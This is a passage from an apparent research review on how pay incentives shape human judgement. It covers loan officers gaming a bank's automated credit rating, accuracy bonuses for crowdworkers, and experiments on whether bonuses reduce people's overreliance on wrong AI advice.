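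Loan officers had a good reason to get borrowers' ratings past the cut-off. They received a fee for each loan they made, and these fees could reach 25% of their fixed salary. Better ratings earned higher fees, but the average fee was about 20 times the gain from improving a rating by one notch, so getting past the cut-off mattered most. Officers lost nothing if the borrower later defaulted. Managers also ranked them against one another every week. Officers had to file documents such as salary certificates, and the bank later checked a random sample of these, but nobody checked each loan before it was made.

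The bank's main systems deleted all but the final rating for each application, but one risk-management system kept every rating. The bank had rarely used that system, and officers generally did not know that it recorded every attempt. It contained 442,255 ratings, an average of 1.83 per application, and one application had 69. The log below is for a €4,000 loan on 4 May 2009, when an application needed a rating of 11 or better.

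| Time | Monthly income entered | Debts entered | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:03 pm | €1,900 | €23,000 | 12 | Rejected by the system |
| 4:14 pm | €1,950 | €23,000 | 12 | Rejected by the system |
| 4:15 pm | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Passed, but the officer rejected it |
| 4:15 pm | €1,950 | €19,000 | 12 | Rejected by the system |
| 4:16 pm | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Accepted |

If the applicant really owed €10,000, the officer had no reason to enter €19,000 in between. The officer seems to have been testing how far the debt figure had to be lowered.

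One log is weak evidence about the other 242,010 applications. Honest officers also correct typing errors, and they may look harder for them after a rejection. To separate corrections from manipulation, Berg and colleagues used a rule change. On 1 January 2009, the bank became more cautious because of the financial crisis and moved the cut-off from 14 to 11, but it left the officers' targets unchanged. The table shows the average number of attempts per application, by first rating.

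| First rating | Attempts with the cut-off at 14 | Attempts with the cut-off at 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.81 (pass) | 1.93 (pass) |
| 12 | 1.93 (pass) | 2.76 (fail) |
| 14 | 2.09 (pass) | 2.58 (fail) |
| 15 | 3.23 (fail) | 2.73 (fail) |

When the cut-off for a pass moved from 14 to 11, the extra attempts moved with it. Officers made almost three attempts on applications first rated 12, up from about two when that rating still passed. They made fewer attempts than before on those first rated 15, presumably because a pass was now four notches away instead of one.

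The changes were also mostly in the part of the rating that officers could most easily influence. After a first rejection, the financial score improved noticeably between the first and last attempts, while the outside credit score and the scores for the customer's history at the bank hardly changed. About 16% of the applications that failed at first ended with a passing rating.

Among loans that only just passed, those with many rating attempts defaulted much more often within a year. The other evidence doesn't rule out that diligent officers were correcting genuine mistakes, but these defaults make that explanation hard to accept. If later attempts had corrected errors, the final rating should have described the borrower at least as well as the first one.

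| Loans with the worst rating that still passed | Defaults after one or two attempts | Defaults after three or more attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at 14 | 7.1% | 12.1% |
| Cut-off at 11 | 7.8% | 10.1% |

All the loans in each row had the same official rating. Further from the cut-off, the number of attempts made no consistent difference. The first rating helped to predict which borrowers would default, but the change from the first rating to the last did not. Defaults were more common when the attempts followed one another quickly and when the officer had reduced the applicant's recorded debts or expenses. Raising the recorded income had no clear link to defaults. An officer would have needed a document to support a higher income but could lower the total debt by leaving out a debt.

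Across all loans, going from one attempt to between two and three raised the default rate by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, from an average of about 2.5%. This estimate holds the characteristics of the loan, customer and officer constant. Officers who had made few loans in recent months tended to make more attempts per application. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), the version published in a journal, reports that the practice is widespread and that low performers manipulate more towards the end of the year. The manipulation lowered the bank's return on equity by an estimated 1.5 percentage points.

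All the officers worked under this bonus system, so the study has no comparison group on a plain salary. The weekly rankings and unchanged targets gave officers the same incentive as the fees. Officers clearly gamed the rating when their success depended on it, but the data can't show how much of this would have stopped if the bank had dropped the bonus and kept the rankings.

### Loan officers and AI reviewers

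These officers could manipulate the automated rating because they had some control over the data that went into it. A reviewer who sees only a recommendation and two buttons doesn't have that control, but many people who work with AI do. A nurse may enter the symptoms, or a caseworker may summarise a file for the system to assess. With a chatbot, an employee can reword the question, or ask the same one again and get a different answer. If the employer pays per completed case, the employee has a motive to keep asking until an answer allows the case to close.

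The European bank's figures also show that a high rate of agreement can mean little. Its officers couldn't override the system, so by that measure they always agreed with it. Only the log of discarded attempts showed that they had not accepted every answer. In the journal's summary of the study, Berg and colleagues say that banks and regulators must either make sure that incentives are not skewed or have reliable ways to detect false entries. Where reviewers can rerun an AI system, detecting false entries would mean keeping every answer it gave, including those that nobody used.

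Pay per loan also differs from a confirmation bonus because, like a share of savings, it rewards an outcome whether or not the system recommends it. The European officers earned money by getting round the system's rejections, whereas a confirmation bonus would have paid them to accept those rejections and given them no reason to alter the data. The loan studies are therefore good evidence that people paid for a particular outcome produce more of it, with some loss of quality, but weaker evidence about people paid to agree with a system.

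The Indian experiment is the best match for AI review in one respect: the officers decided on a finished file, without meeting the applicants or being able to collect information of their own. Their reduced effort under approval pay should carry over fairly well to reviewers on similar pay, but the size of the effect may not. The officers had no recommendation to start from, and having one on the screen makes it easier to skip reading the file. But a good AI system may already have removed most of the bad cases, leaving fewer errors for a careless reviewer to miss.

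How far the American result applies to other reviewers depends on what they know beyond the recommendation. The officers in that pilot had interviewed the applicants and seem to have stopped using what they learned. A doctor who has examined a patient could similarly disregard the examination when reviewing an AI diagnosis. A reviewer who knows only the recommendation has no such knowledge to ignore, but in that case the review has no clear purpose.

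Bad loan approvals eventually come to light, unlike bad approvals in much AI review. The American bank took about a year to notice the defaults and stop its pilot. It had no comparable figure for the applicants it rejected, because a bank does not learn whether they would have repaid. If an employer paid reviewers to confirm refusals, most of the resulting errors would be hidden in the same way, and the scheme could run for years without anything like a default rate to reveal them. The employer would have to look for errors deliberately, as in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the reform of auditors' pay included repeating a sample of audits.

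## Do bonuses improve the judgements of crowdworkers?

Crowdwork resembles AI review more closely than lending does. Crowdworkers do short tasks, such as labelling a picture or typing out a recording, and earn a small sum for each. They rarely have any contact with the employer beyond a page of instructions. Someone paid per case to approve or reject AI recommendations has much the same job. The best-known experiments on crowdworkers' pay involved no AI advice, so they show how money affects people's unaided judgement.

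*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) describes how payment works on Amazon Mechanical Turk, one of the most popular crowdwork platforms. The employer, called a requester, posts a task with a fixed fee. When a worker submits the task, the requester approves or rejects it. If the task is rejected, the worker isn't paid and their approval rating, the share of their past tasks that requesters have approved, goes down. A requester who approves the work can add a bonus, whether or not the task description mentioned one.

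A crowdworker's fee is never quite certain. This uncertainty can encourage careful work, but only if the requester has something reliable to check the work against. If the requester has only an AI's answers, workers who override the AI risk losing the fee even when they are right.

### Higher fees and the amount of work

In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, Mason and Watts (2009) tested whether higher pay improves crowdwork. In one task, workers put shuffled traffic-camera images back in order. Watts explained in a lecture reported by The Penn Gazette that the images were taken two seconds apart, which made the task hard when traffic was slow. Mason and Watts set three levels of pay. Workers on higher pay did more tasks, but their work was no more accurate.

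The magazine calls the extra money a bonus for accuracy, but Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, describe it as a fixed payment for each completed task. That makes the result less surprising, because a worker on a fixed fee does best by handing in the minimum acceptable work and starting the next task. Similarly, doubling the fee for a reviewer paid per case would make the job more attractive but give the reviewer no more reason to check each case carefully.

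Mason and Watts had another explanation, that workers seem to have taken the fee on offer as a guide to what the work was worth, so the better paid felt no more generously treated than the others. In a survey after the task, workers always named a fair payment somewhat above what they had received, and those who had received more named a higher figure. The form of pay did matter, as a quota produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate.

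### Mixed results from accuracy bonuses

Harris (2011) asked crowdworkers to judge how relevant résumés were to a job, a task close to what recruiters do with AI recommendations. According to Ho and colleagues' summary, workers who could earn a bonus for good judgements spent more time on the task and did it better.

In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared 14 financial, social and mixed incentive schemes on Mechanical Turk. Most made little difference to accuracy, but the bonuses were only three cents on top of a 30-cent fee. Two schemes did produce better work. Both tied a worker's pay to other workers' answers, and one penalised workers who disagreed with the others. With so many schemes, one or two could stand out by luck, but there is also a good reason why these might work. Workers who can't see the other answers have to guess what careful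 people would say, and the correct answer is usually the best guess.

Yin and colleagues had workers do two tasks of the same kind in a row, each for one cent plus a possible bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents. To earn the bonus, some workers had to click a moving target more than 400 times in three minutes, and others had to find all five differences between two pictures. When the bonus was the same for both tasks, its size had no detectable effect on how hard workers tried.

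Changing the bonus did have an effect. Workers whose bonus rose from 4 to 32 cents improved by 49 clicks more between the two tasks than workers who stayed at 4 cents. Workers whose bonus fell from 32 to 4 cents had a change 64 clicks worse than workers who stayed at 32 cents, and 36 clicks worse than workers who stayed at 4 cents. An employer who offers a generous accuracy bonus and later cuts it may therefore get less effort than if the bonus had always been small.

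The same pattern appeared more weakly in the picture task. Yin and colleagues suggest that workers found this task more interesting and so depended less on the money. Holstein and colleagues also cite research by Liang and colleagues in which the effect of pay on effort depended on how interested workers already were in the task. Both findings fit the earlier suggestion that pay affects a bored reviewer more than a conscientious one.

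Yin and colleagues also excluded workers who could not say afterwards whether their bonus had changed. Excluding them makes sense in a study of how people react to a change, but the effect in a whole workforce would probably be smaller, because some people do not notice what they are paid for each case.

### Large enough to notice

Ho and colleagues tried to explain why these studies disagreed. In their first experiment, 1,000 workers corrected spelling in an article of 500 to 700 words, to which the researchers had added 20 errors. The basic fee was 50 cents. Some workers got an extra dollar regardless of their results, and others got it only if they found at least 75% of the errors that other workers had found. Half of each group were told that a single correct answer would guarantee the basic fee. The table compares the average number of errors found with the average under ordinary pay.

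| Extra pay | Fee at risk of rejection | Fee guaranteed after one error found |
|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | 1.5 fewer |
| $1 for everyone | 1.3 more | About the same as the baseline |
| $1 for finding 75% | 1.3 more | No significant difference from the group at left |

The accuracy bonus worked, and it cost less than giving everyone an extra dollar because not every worker earned it. Total pay averaged 97 cents per worker with the accuracy bonus, compared with $1.50 when everyone got the dollar.

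The unconditional dollar also improved the work, which seems to contradict Mason and Watts. Ho and colleagues think fear of rejection explains this. The more a task pays, the more a worker loses if the requester rejects the work, so a higher fee acts like a bonus for acceptable work. Performance dropped when the fee was guaranteed, which fits this explanation. They suggest that workers in earlier studies where higher pay made no difference may have had less reason to fear rejection, because the tasks were easy or the instructions were clear about what was expected.

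Gratitude was another possible explanation, because workers had learned about the extra dollar only after accepting the task, and a pleasant surprise can make people work harder. A second experiment tested this by having workers mark 20 pairs of images, half of them identical, as the same or different. Those who knew from the start that they would earn $1.50 did as well as those who expected 50 cents and then learned of an extra dollar. Workers who could earn the dollar only by getting 80% of the pairs right did best.

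Ho and colleagues repeated the proofreading task with bonuses of 5 cents, 50 cents and a dollar for finding 75% of the errors. The 5-cent bonus brought no improvement. Across the whole range, an extra dollar was associated with 1.4 more errors found, with smaller gains at the upper end. This could explain both of the earlier disappointing results. Shaw and colleagues' three-cent bonus may have been too small to matter. Yin and colleagues' smallest bonus was four times the basic fee, so their workers may already have been trying as hard as they could. Their study also had no group without a bonus, so we can't tell whether the bonuses helped.

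A very small bonus might do harm. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), who gave students 50 questions from intelligence tests. A large enough payment per correct answer improved the results, but students offered a very small payment did worse than those offered none. The small payment may have weakened students' wish to do well for its own sake, although psychologists disagree about that explanation.

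### When effort can improve the answer

Even a good-sized bonus helps only on tasks where trying harder leads to better answers, which Ho and colleagues call effort-responsive. They tested the idea on four tasks, using time spent as a rough measure of effort and always offering a one-dollar bonus.

| Task | Did workers on ordinary pay do better if they spent more time? | Did a bonus improve the work? |
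|---|---|---|
| Finding spelling errors | Yes, 0.42 more errors found per minute | Yes |
| Comparing pairs of images | Yes, 0.17 more correct answers per minute | Yes |
| Copying out handwriting | No clear link | Hardly |
| Transcribing heavily accented speech | No clear link | No |

Bonuses probably failed for different reasons in the two tasks. Workers copying handwriting already got 95.2% of the words right on ordinary pay, which left little room for improvement. On the harder of the two texts, the bonus group did very slightly better, at 93.5% against 92.3%. In the speech task, accuracy on ordinary pay was only 75.4%, so workers had plenty of room to improve. But three thresholds for the bonus made no difference, and workers with and without a bonus did about equally well on most words. Presumably some workers could not make out the words however often they listened.

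Reviewing AI recommendations can require both effort and knowledge. A bonus could lead more of Beck and colleagues' reviewers to compare the digits, but it could do little to prevent errors that depended on the counting rules unless the reviewers had a rulebook and enough time to read it.

The evidence for effort-responsiveness is only suggestive, because it comes from four tasks and workers who took longer may also have been more conscientious or more skilled. But it is consistent with older laboratory research. Camerer and Hogarth's (1999) review of 74 papers, which Ho and colleagues cite, found that performance pay raised average results where effort improves performance, for example in memory and clerical tasks.

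Ho and colleagues recommend that, before introducing a bonus, requesters give the task to a small group on fixed pay and see whether those who spend more time do better. Employers of people who review AI recommendations could do the same, provided that everyone reviewed the same cases. Otherwise, reviewers with harder cases would take longer and make more mistakes, and checking might wrongly appear useless.

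### What workers believe about the bonus

Effort also has to seem worthwhile to the worker. Ho and colleagues' model replaces the actual chances of payment with the chances that a worker expects. For work of quality q, a fee p and a bonus b, the worker's expected gain is

p × Pr(fee | q) + b × Pr(bonus | q) − c(q),

where Pr(fee | q) and Pr(bonus | q) are the worker's own estimates of the chance of receiving each payment, and c(q) is the cost of working to that standard. Careful work pays if it raises the first two terms by more than it raises the third.

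Suppose careful proofreading takes five extra minutes, and the worker could earn 50 cents elsewhere in that time. The requester pays a basic fee regardless of quality and offers a dollar bonus for reaching a certain standard. A worker who thinks that care raises the chance of the bonus from 20% to 80% expects to gain 60 cents from it, and so reads carefully. Another worker, who may be equally good at the task, thinks care raises the chance only from 20% to 50%, expects to gain 30 cents, and skims. If the bonus were 5 cents, both would skim.

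The way a requester describes the target can change these beliefs. Ho and colleagues offered some workers the dollar for finding at least five errors and others for finding 25% of the errors that other workers had found. The text had 20 errors, so 25% could never be more than five. Yet workers with the percentage target found 1.9 more errors on average, perhaps because they did not know how many errors there were and aimed high to be safe. Workers with a 100% target did not find significantly more errors on average than workers with no bonus. Some may have decided that they had no chance and given up.

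People who review AI recommendations may know even less about their chances of earning a bonus. They often don't find out which of their decisions an auditor later found to be wrong, so they can't tell whether checking for longer brought them closer to a bonus. Telling them about these errors would probably strengthen the incentive at no extra cost per decision.

Crowdworkers also differ from many of the people who review AI recommendations. Holstein and colleagues cite *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, by Mao, Kamar and colleagues, as evidence that volunteers and paid crowdworkers differ systematically in motivation and quality of work. Doctors and caseworkers, who have salaries and professional duties, may respond to bonuses differently from both groups. The findings should apply best to reviewers who do short tasks at home for a fee.

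### Paying workers whose answers match

All of Ho and colleagues' bonuses required some standard to measure the work against. The requester often doesn't know the right answer, which is why the task needs a person. One solution, called output agreement, is to give two workers the same task and pay both if their answers match. More elaborate schemes, known as peer prediction, also score each worker using other workers' answers, but are designed not to reward lazy or coordinated answers. Yin and colleagues recommended studying these methods for tasks where checking the work directly is impossible or too expensive.

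Output agreement can work even if the other answer comes from an AI, as long as the worker can't see it. Take a yes/no task on which the worker is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They match when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, or 74%.

If the worker takes more care and becomes 90% accurate, the share of matches rises to 82%. A worker who guesses at random matches half the time. Effort therefore increases the worker's pay, even though nobody has established the right answers.

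If workers can see the AI's answer on the screen, paying them to match it becomes a bonus for confirmation. A worker who copies the answer matches it in 100% of cases without doing any work. A worker who never makes a mistake would match it in only 90% of cases and would lose the payment whenever the AI was wrong.

Copying the AI makes the worker's answers more accurate, since the AI is right 90% of the time and the worker only 80%. But the requester already had the AI's answers and has paid for a second copy. Independent answers would have been more useful, even with more mistakes. Out of 100 cases, an independent worker and the AI would agree on 74 and be right in 72 of those, or about 97%. The 26 cases where they disagree would include eight of the AI's ten errors, and the requester could send just those 26 to a third person. If the worker copies the AI, there are no disagreements, so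 the requester can't use them to find the errors.

These figures depend on the worker's and the AI's errors being independent. If a blurred picture misleads both, they will agree more often, and their agreement will be weaker evidence that they are right.

### Removing the reward for a standard answer

Simple output agreement can also pay reviewers more for giving the same answer every time than for judging honestly. Suppose two moderators judge flagged posts, 90% of which are acceptable, and each moderator is right 80% of the time. They match on 68% of posts if both judge honestly, but on all of them if both call every post acceptable.

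Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) proposed a bonus that workers can't earn by giving the same answer to every task. It rewards two workers for agreeing on the same task and subtracts an amount based on how often their answers to different tasks match. Workers who give the same answer to everything match just as often on different tasks, so the two amounts cancel. If everyone else works hard and reports honestly, a worker does best by doing the same.

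Applied to the two moderators, the calculation looks like this. The last row assumes an AI that is right 90% of the time.

| What both moderators do | Matches on the same post | Matches on different posts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge each post honestly | 68% | 61.5% | 6.5 points |
| Call everything acceptable | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Copy the AI's answer | 100% | 70.5% | 29.5 points |

The correction removes the reward for calling everything acceptable but makes copying the AI far more profitable than honest work. The AI's answers vary from post to post, as a careful moderator's would, so the formula counts copied answers as a sign of effort. For peer prediction to work, there must therefore be both a rule against lazy answers and no easy shared source for workers to copy.

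Someone reviewing an AI's recommendation normally has to see it, so giving the same answer isn't evidence that they checked it. The requester could ask for the reviewer's own answer before showing the recommendation, but the reviewer would then have to work out every case.

### Crowdworkers with their own chatbots

Hiding the AI's answer on the task page no longer guarantees independent work, because a crowdworker can paste the question into a chatbot and submit the reply. Two workers who use the same chatbot will often submit the same answer. Both output agreement and the corrected scheme would then pay them for matching, and they would look like excellent workers to the requester.

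A requester who suspects this can ask the chatbot the same questions and look for agreement between workers that the chatbot's answers don't explain. In the moderation example, an AI that is right 90% of the time would call 180 of 1,000 posts unacceptable, and half of those calls would be wrong. On these 180 posts, two honest moderators' answers would match 68% of the time when they judged the same post and 50% of the time when they judged different posts, a difference of 18 points. Two moderators who copied the AI would reject all 180, so their answers would always match and the difference would be zero. Paying workers based on this difference would reward independent judgement even if the requester didn't know which posts were acceptable.

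Most of the information comes from the posts that the AI labels unacceptable. On the 820 posts it labels acceptable, only 10 of which are unacceptable, the honest moderators' advantage shrinks to less than one point. Detecting copying could therefore take many cases. The test also depends on guessing which chatbot the workers used. If two workers both used a different one, agreement caused by its distinctive mistakes would look like independent judgement.

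Widespread copying would also hurt honest workers. On the 180 posts, an honest moderator paired with someone who copies the AI would match them half the time, whether the two judged the same post or different posts. The difference between the two rates is zero, so the honest moderator would earn nothing from the scheme either.

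## Do bonuses for accuracy stop people accepting wrong AI advice?

The crowdworkers in Ho and colleagues' experiments had to find every answer themselves. When people are shown an AI's answer, they can also be right by copying it, and an accuracy bonus pays the same whether they copy the answer or check it (unlike the independence bonus that Holstein and colleagues tested). Experiments have found both that accuracy bonuses can make people check more and that they can make people rely on the AI more, which people might do if they think it knows better than they do.

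Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether bonuses stop people accepting wrong AI advice. If a bonus makes reviewers override the AI more often, they may catch more of its errors but also reject more of its correct recommendations, and the two effects can cancel out.

### More money, fewer missed errors

The most encouraging result comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), in which people tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. The paper defines overreliance as agreeing with the AI when it is wrong, which this report calls a missed error. In one of the paper's five studies, with 114 participants, the researchers varied the payment for a correct answer. People who could earn more accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

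Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by weighing the benefit of checking against the effort it takes, much like the inequality derived earlier. The bonus raised the benefit. Other studies in the paper reduced the effort by having the AI explain its answer. Explanations made no difference on easy mazes, but they reduced missed errors on harder ones, where following the explanation was much less work than solving the maze. They also helped more when they were easier to follow.

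Mazes are a favourable case for a bonus because anyone who puts in the effort to trace the path can find out whether it leads to the exit. A reviewer who examines a benefit claim more closely may still not know whether the AI's recommendation is right.

### A prize for the most accurate 10%

Beck and colleagues found no such effect in their experiment with emissions tables, which had far more participants. The half who could win the £0.75 prize overrode the AI slightly more often, and so made slightly more wrong overrides, but the differences were too small to matter and accuracy did not improve. In the regression, the bonus had no significant effect on accuracy, overrides, missed errors or wrong overrides. The abstract of the journal version (2026) reports the same result.

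The null result is informative because a sample this large would probably have revealed a gain in accuracy of much more than two percentage points. The study also varied whether participants had to type in the right value after an override. This split them into groups of about the same size, and a two-point difference in raw accuracy between those groups was statistically significant (p = .028), although it disappeared in the regression. People overrode less when doing so required a few seconds of typing, but the bonus did not noticeably increase overrides.

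Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have failed because the task was too hard for motivation to help, the prize was too small, or the top 10% was out of reach. All three explanations are plausible. With one person in ten winning, the average payout was 7.5p per person, or less than a penny per table. Winning also required knowing how emissions are counted. Most reviewers missed the error that depended on the counting rules. In a table from the company BlackBerry, the AI's figure was right, but only 21% of reviewers left it alone, because recognising that it was right required knowing that there are two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. Someone who got both tables wrong was unlikely to finish in the top 10%, however carefully they compared digits in the others.

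Beck and colleagues also suspect that most reviewers were already trying hard. People often spent longer on a table than the researchers had expected, and some wrote in to say they cared about the task. The AI's first three suggestions were all correct for half the reviewers and all wrong for the rest, but this made no difference to later decisions, which suggests that people judged each table afresh. Still, in the regression, reviewers who took longer were more accurate and missed fewer errors, so some of the faster ones might have done better with a stronger reason to slow down.

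### An hour's pay for 80% accuracy

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) offered a much larger bonus in *Human-AI Complementarity*. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, paid people on Prolific by the hour to judge whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model, were factually accurate. Raters could search the web, and some also had an AI assistant that had researched the sentence. In the bonus groups, anyone who completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% of them right earned an extra hour's pay.

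The table gives accuracy on 280 sentences about which the assistant was unsure. Its own verdict was right on only 60.5% of them.

| What the rater saw | No bonus | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 72.4% |
| The same, plus the assistant's reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | Slightly lower |

None of the differences between the two columns is statistically significant.

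One comparison did favour the bonus. Among raters who worked without the assistant, those with a bonus were right on 67.1% of the sentences that the assistant judged wrongly, and those without one were right on 61.4% (p = .049). These raters never saw the assistant's wrong verdicts, so the difference is not evidence that a bonus helps people resist bad advice. The sentences were harder for people as well as for the AI, and the bonus may have helped people with hard sentences in general. The evidence for that is also weak, because the p-value is so close to .05 and the study made many comparisons.

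Only the raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict could be misled by them. Without a bonus, these raters were right 86% of the time when the verdict was right. Their overall accuracy was 69.8%, which implies that they were right only about 45% of the time when the verdict was wrong, well below the 61% that people managed alone. Even with a bonus, raters who saw the reasoning and verdict did significantly worse on the sentences where the verdict was wrong than unassisted raters who were offered the same bonus.

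Raters who saw only search results and quotations were not misled in this way, with or without a bonus. For this task, hiding the AI's conclusion prevented more missed errors than doubling the hourly wage.

The rule for earning the bonus may also have weakened its effect. A rater who is right 67% of the time has about a 36% chance of reaching 80% accuracy over six sentences, which takes at least five correct ratings. Over 14 sentences, roughly what raters completed in an hour, the chance falls to about 11%. Raters could therefore improve their chance of earning the bonus by rating fewer sentences. Those offered the bonus did work more slowly, by about the same amount whatever they saw on the screen, but this could reflect care, an attempt to improve their odds, or both.

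### When the AI is almost always wrong

Instead of confirming or overriding a recommendation, reviewers can sometimes say they don't know and pass the case on. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied this option in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, which covers five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants saw six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, and an AI model that got almost every question wrong.

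Three of the experiments tested the effect of monetary stakes. Some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer, while the others had no money at stake. Each cell below gives the figure without stakes, then the figure with them.

| Experiment | Correct answers, with AI | Declined to answer, with AI | Declined to answer, no AI |
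|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request (812 people) | 10% → 17% | 1% → 2% | 17% → 21% |
| Advice on request, reminder of the payment rule at every question (843 people) | 11% → 16% | 2% → 8% | 32% → 41% |
| Advice always on screen, same reminders (853 people) | 7% → 14% | 1% → 7% | 35% → 39% |

Bonuses made people with access to the AI noticeably more accurate in all three experiments. When people had to ask for advice, those offered bonuses asked less often. In the second experiment, they asked on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. The accuracy comparison was exploratory because the researchers had planned to test how often people declined, but a chance result would be unlikely to appear in all three experiments.

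Even with this improvement, people did far worse than they did without the AI. In the second and third experiments, participants without AI answered about 27% of the questions correctly, whether or not money was at stake. Having the AI lowered their accuracy by 17 to 20 percentage points, and the financial incentive reversed about a third of that drop.

Hardly any participants with the AI answered "I don't know", even though doing so would have saved them money on average. The payment rule and the figures in the table imply that participants with the AI lost an average of between 36 and 39 cents over the six questions, while those without it lost between 3 and 8 cents. Anyone who answered "I don't know" to all six would have lost nothing.

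Confidence probably explains much of this. When a right answer earns as much as a wrong one costs, it makes sense for people to answer if they think they are more likely right than wrong. In the first of the three experiments, people with both the AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average, compared with 37.7 for those with money at stake but no AI. Higher stakes make people more careful about doubts they already have, but those with the AI had few doubts.

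The study's design exaggerates the harm AI advice does in ordinary use. Marcoccia and colleagues picked questions their model would get wrong, so following its advice was nearly always a mistake. They note that nobody has tested whether AI advice reduces how often people say "I don't know" by as much when the AI is usually right.

Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* found something similar with reasoning puzzles. They secretly controlled whether an AI assistant gave right or wrong answers, and let people decide whether to consult it. In the first of three experiments, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without an assistant when the AI was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong, according to the paper's abstract. In a later experiment, half of the 450 participants could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right, according to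 PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. This changed how well people did overall, but a faulty AI still made them less accurate. Because the bonus always came with feedback, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the money. Few reviewers get instant feedback at work, either.

### Losing money for each mistake

People often work harder to avoid losing money than to gain the same amount. In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) tried to use this tendency to reduce overreliance on AI. Workers on Mechanical Turk judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each review, they decided alone, saw an AI's verdict, then made a final decision. The AI was wrong about half of the reviews.

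Some workers received a flat payment. The others were told they could earn a bonus on top of $5 and would lose part of it with each mistake. For half of the reviews, a mistake cost 80 cents out of a possible $2, and for the other half it cost 10 cents out of a possible $1. The researchers analysed the answers of 85 people, after excluding workers who failed attention checks and similar tests.

Accuracy was 48% under flat pay and 49% with the bonus, no better than chance. With 80 cents at stake, though, workers whose first answer was wrong switched to the AI's correct verdict more often than workers on flat pay (p = .008). When their first answer was right and the AI's verdict was wrong, they kept their answer about as often as workers on flat pay. With 10 cents at stake, workers whose first answer was right switched to the AI's wrong verdict more often than workers on flat pay (p = .013).

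Haduong and Smith report in their abstract that people rejected wrong advice more often when the stakes were high than when they were low. This is true when the two bonus conditions are compared with each other, but compared with flat pay, neither bonus reduced missed errors and the smaller one increased them. In a second experiment, with 76 people, the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict. The bonus again did not help people reject wrong advice, and people with 10 cents at stake again did worse than those on flat pay.

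These samples are small, and the remaining workers may not be typical, because about three quarters of all submissions failed the researchers' checks. The larger bonus was also hard to keep. Workers lost the full $2 after three mistakes, and someone guessing at random has only about a one-in-seven chance of making fewer than three mistakes in eight reviews.

### Bonuses that increase reliance

Researchers who study managers often have the opposite worry, that people ignore good advice from algorithms. In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (2024; published in *Management Science* in 2026), Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues had almost 1,500 people estimate prices with an algorithm's help. Some received a fixed payment, some earned more for better estimates, and some competed in a tournament. Both kinds of performance pay made people rely on the algorithm more than fixed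 pay did.

Older experiments had suggested the opposite. *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, an earlier abstract by Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, cites work by Arkes and colleagues (1986) and Ashton (1990) in which payment for performance seemed to make people trust their own efforts when they would have done better to follow the algorithm. A reviewer with money at stake may feel that accepting the computer's answer is too little work to earn the money.

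An accuracy bonus may push people towards whatever they believe is most accurate, which would explain the price experiment. Someone who thinks the algorithm estimates prices better than they can will follow it more closely when a good estimate earns a bonus. This would also explain why Haduong and Smith's workers, who could not tell fake reviews from genuine ones, took more of the AI's correct advice when mistakes were expensive. Deferring more helps if the AI is usually better, but the bonus can then also increase missed errors, because people will defer more when the AI is wrong too.

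### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in too many ways for any single comparison to settle whether bonuses stop people accepting wrong AI advice. The table describes how the bonus worked in each of the five experiments where missed errors can be separated from overall accuracy.

| Experiment | Size of the bonus | How people earned it | Effect on missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Varied | By giving correct answers | Fewer with higher pay |
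| Beck and colleagues | £0.75 on top of £1.95 | By finishing in the top 10% | No meaningful effect |
| Jain and colleagues | One hour's pay | By getting at least 80% right | No improvement when raters saw the AI's reasoning and verdict |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Up to $0.60 on top of £0.30 | 10 cents per correct answer, minus 10 cents per wrong one | Somewhat fewer |
| Haduong and Smith | Up to $3 on top of $5 | By avoiding mistakes | None with the larger penalty, more with the smaller |

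The size of a bonus explains little by itself. A bonus worth an hour's pay did not make raters less likely to accept a wrong verdict, whereas 10 cents per answer helped people reject wrong facts about films. Size does seem to matter within a single task, since Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people missed fewer errors as the reward rose. The film payments were also large for the work involved, because a participant could earn more from six right answers than from the basic fee.

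In the two experiments where people missed fewer errors, every answer counted towards the payment. Beck and colleagues and Jain and colleagues paid the bonus only to people who reached a threshold, so catching one more error usually earned nothing. This seems likely to be part of why the results differ, but Haduong and Smith also tied money to each answer and had no success. None of these studies compared a payment per answer with a threshold on the same task.

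Ho and colleagues found that bonuses work only where effort improves the answer, and this should also hold when people have AI advice. The bonus worked for the mazes, where people could verify a path, but not for the fake reviews, which they could not spot. The film questions fall in between. People knew roughly a quarter of the answers on their own, and the bonus seems to have helped them stick to some of those when the AI contradicted them, but it gave them no way to find out the rest.

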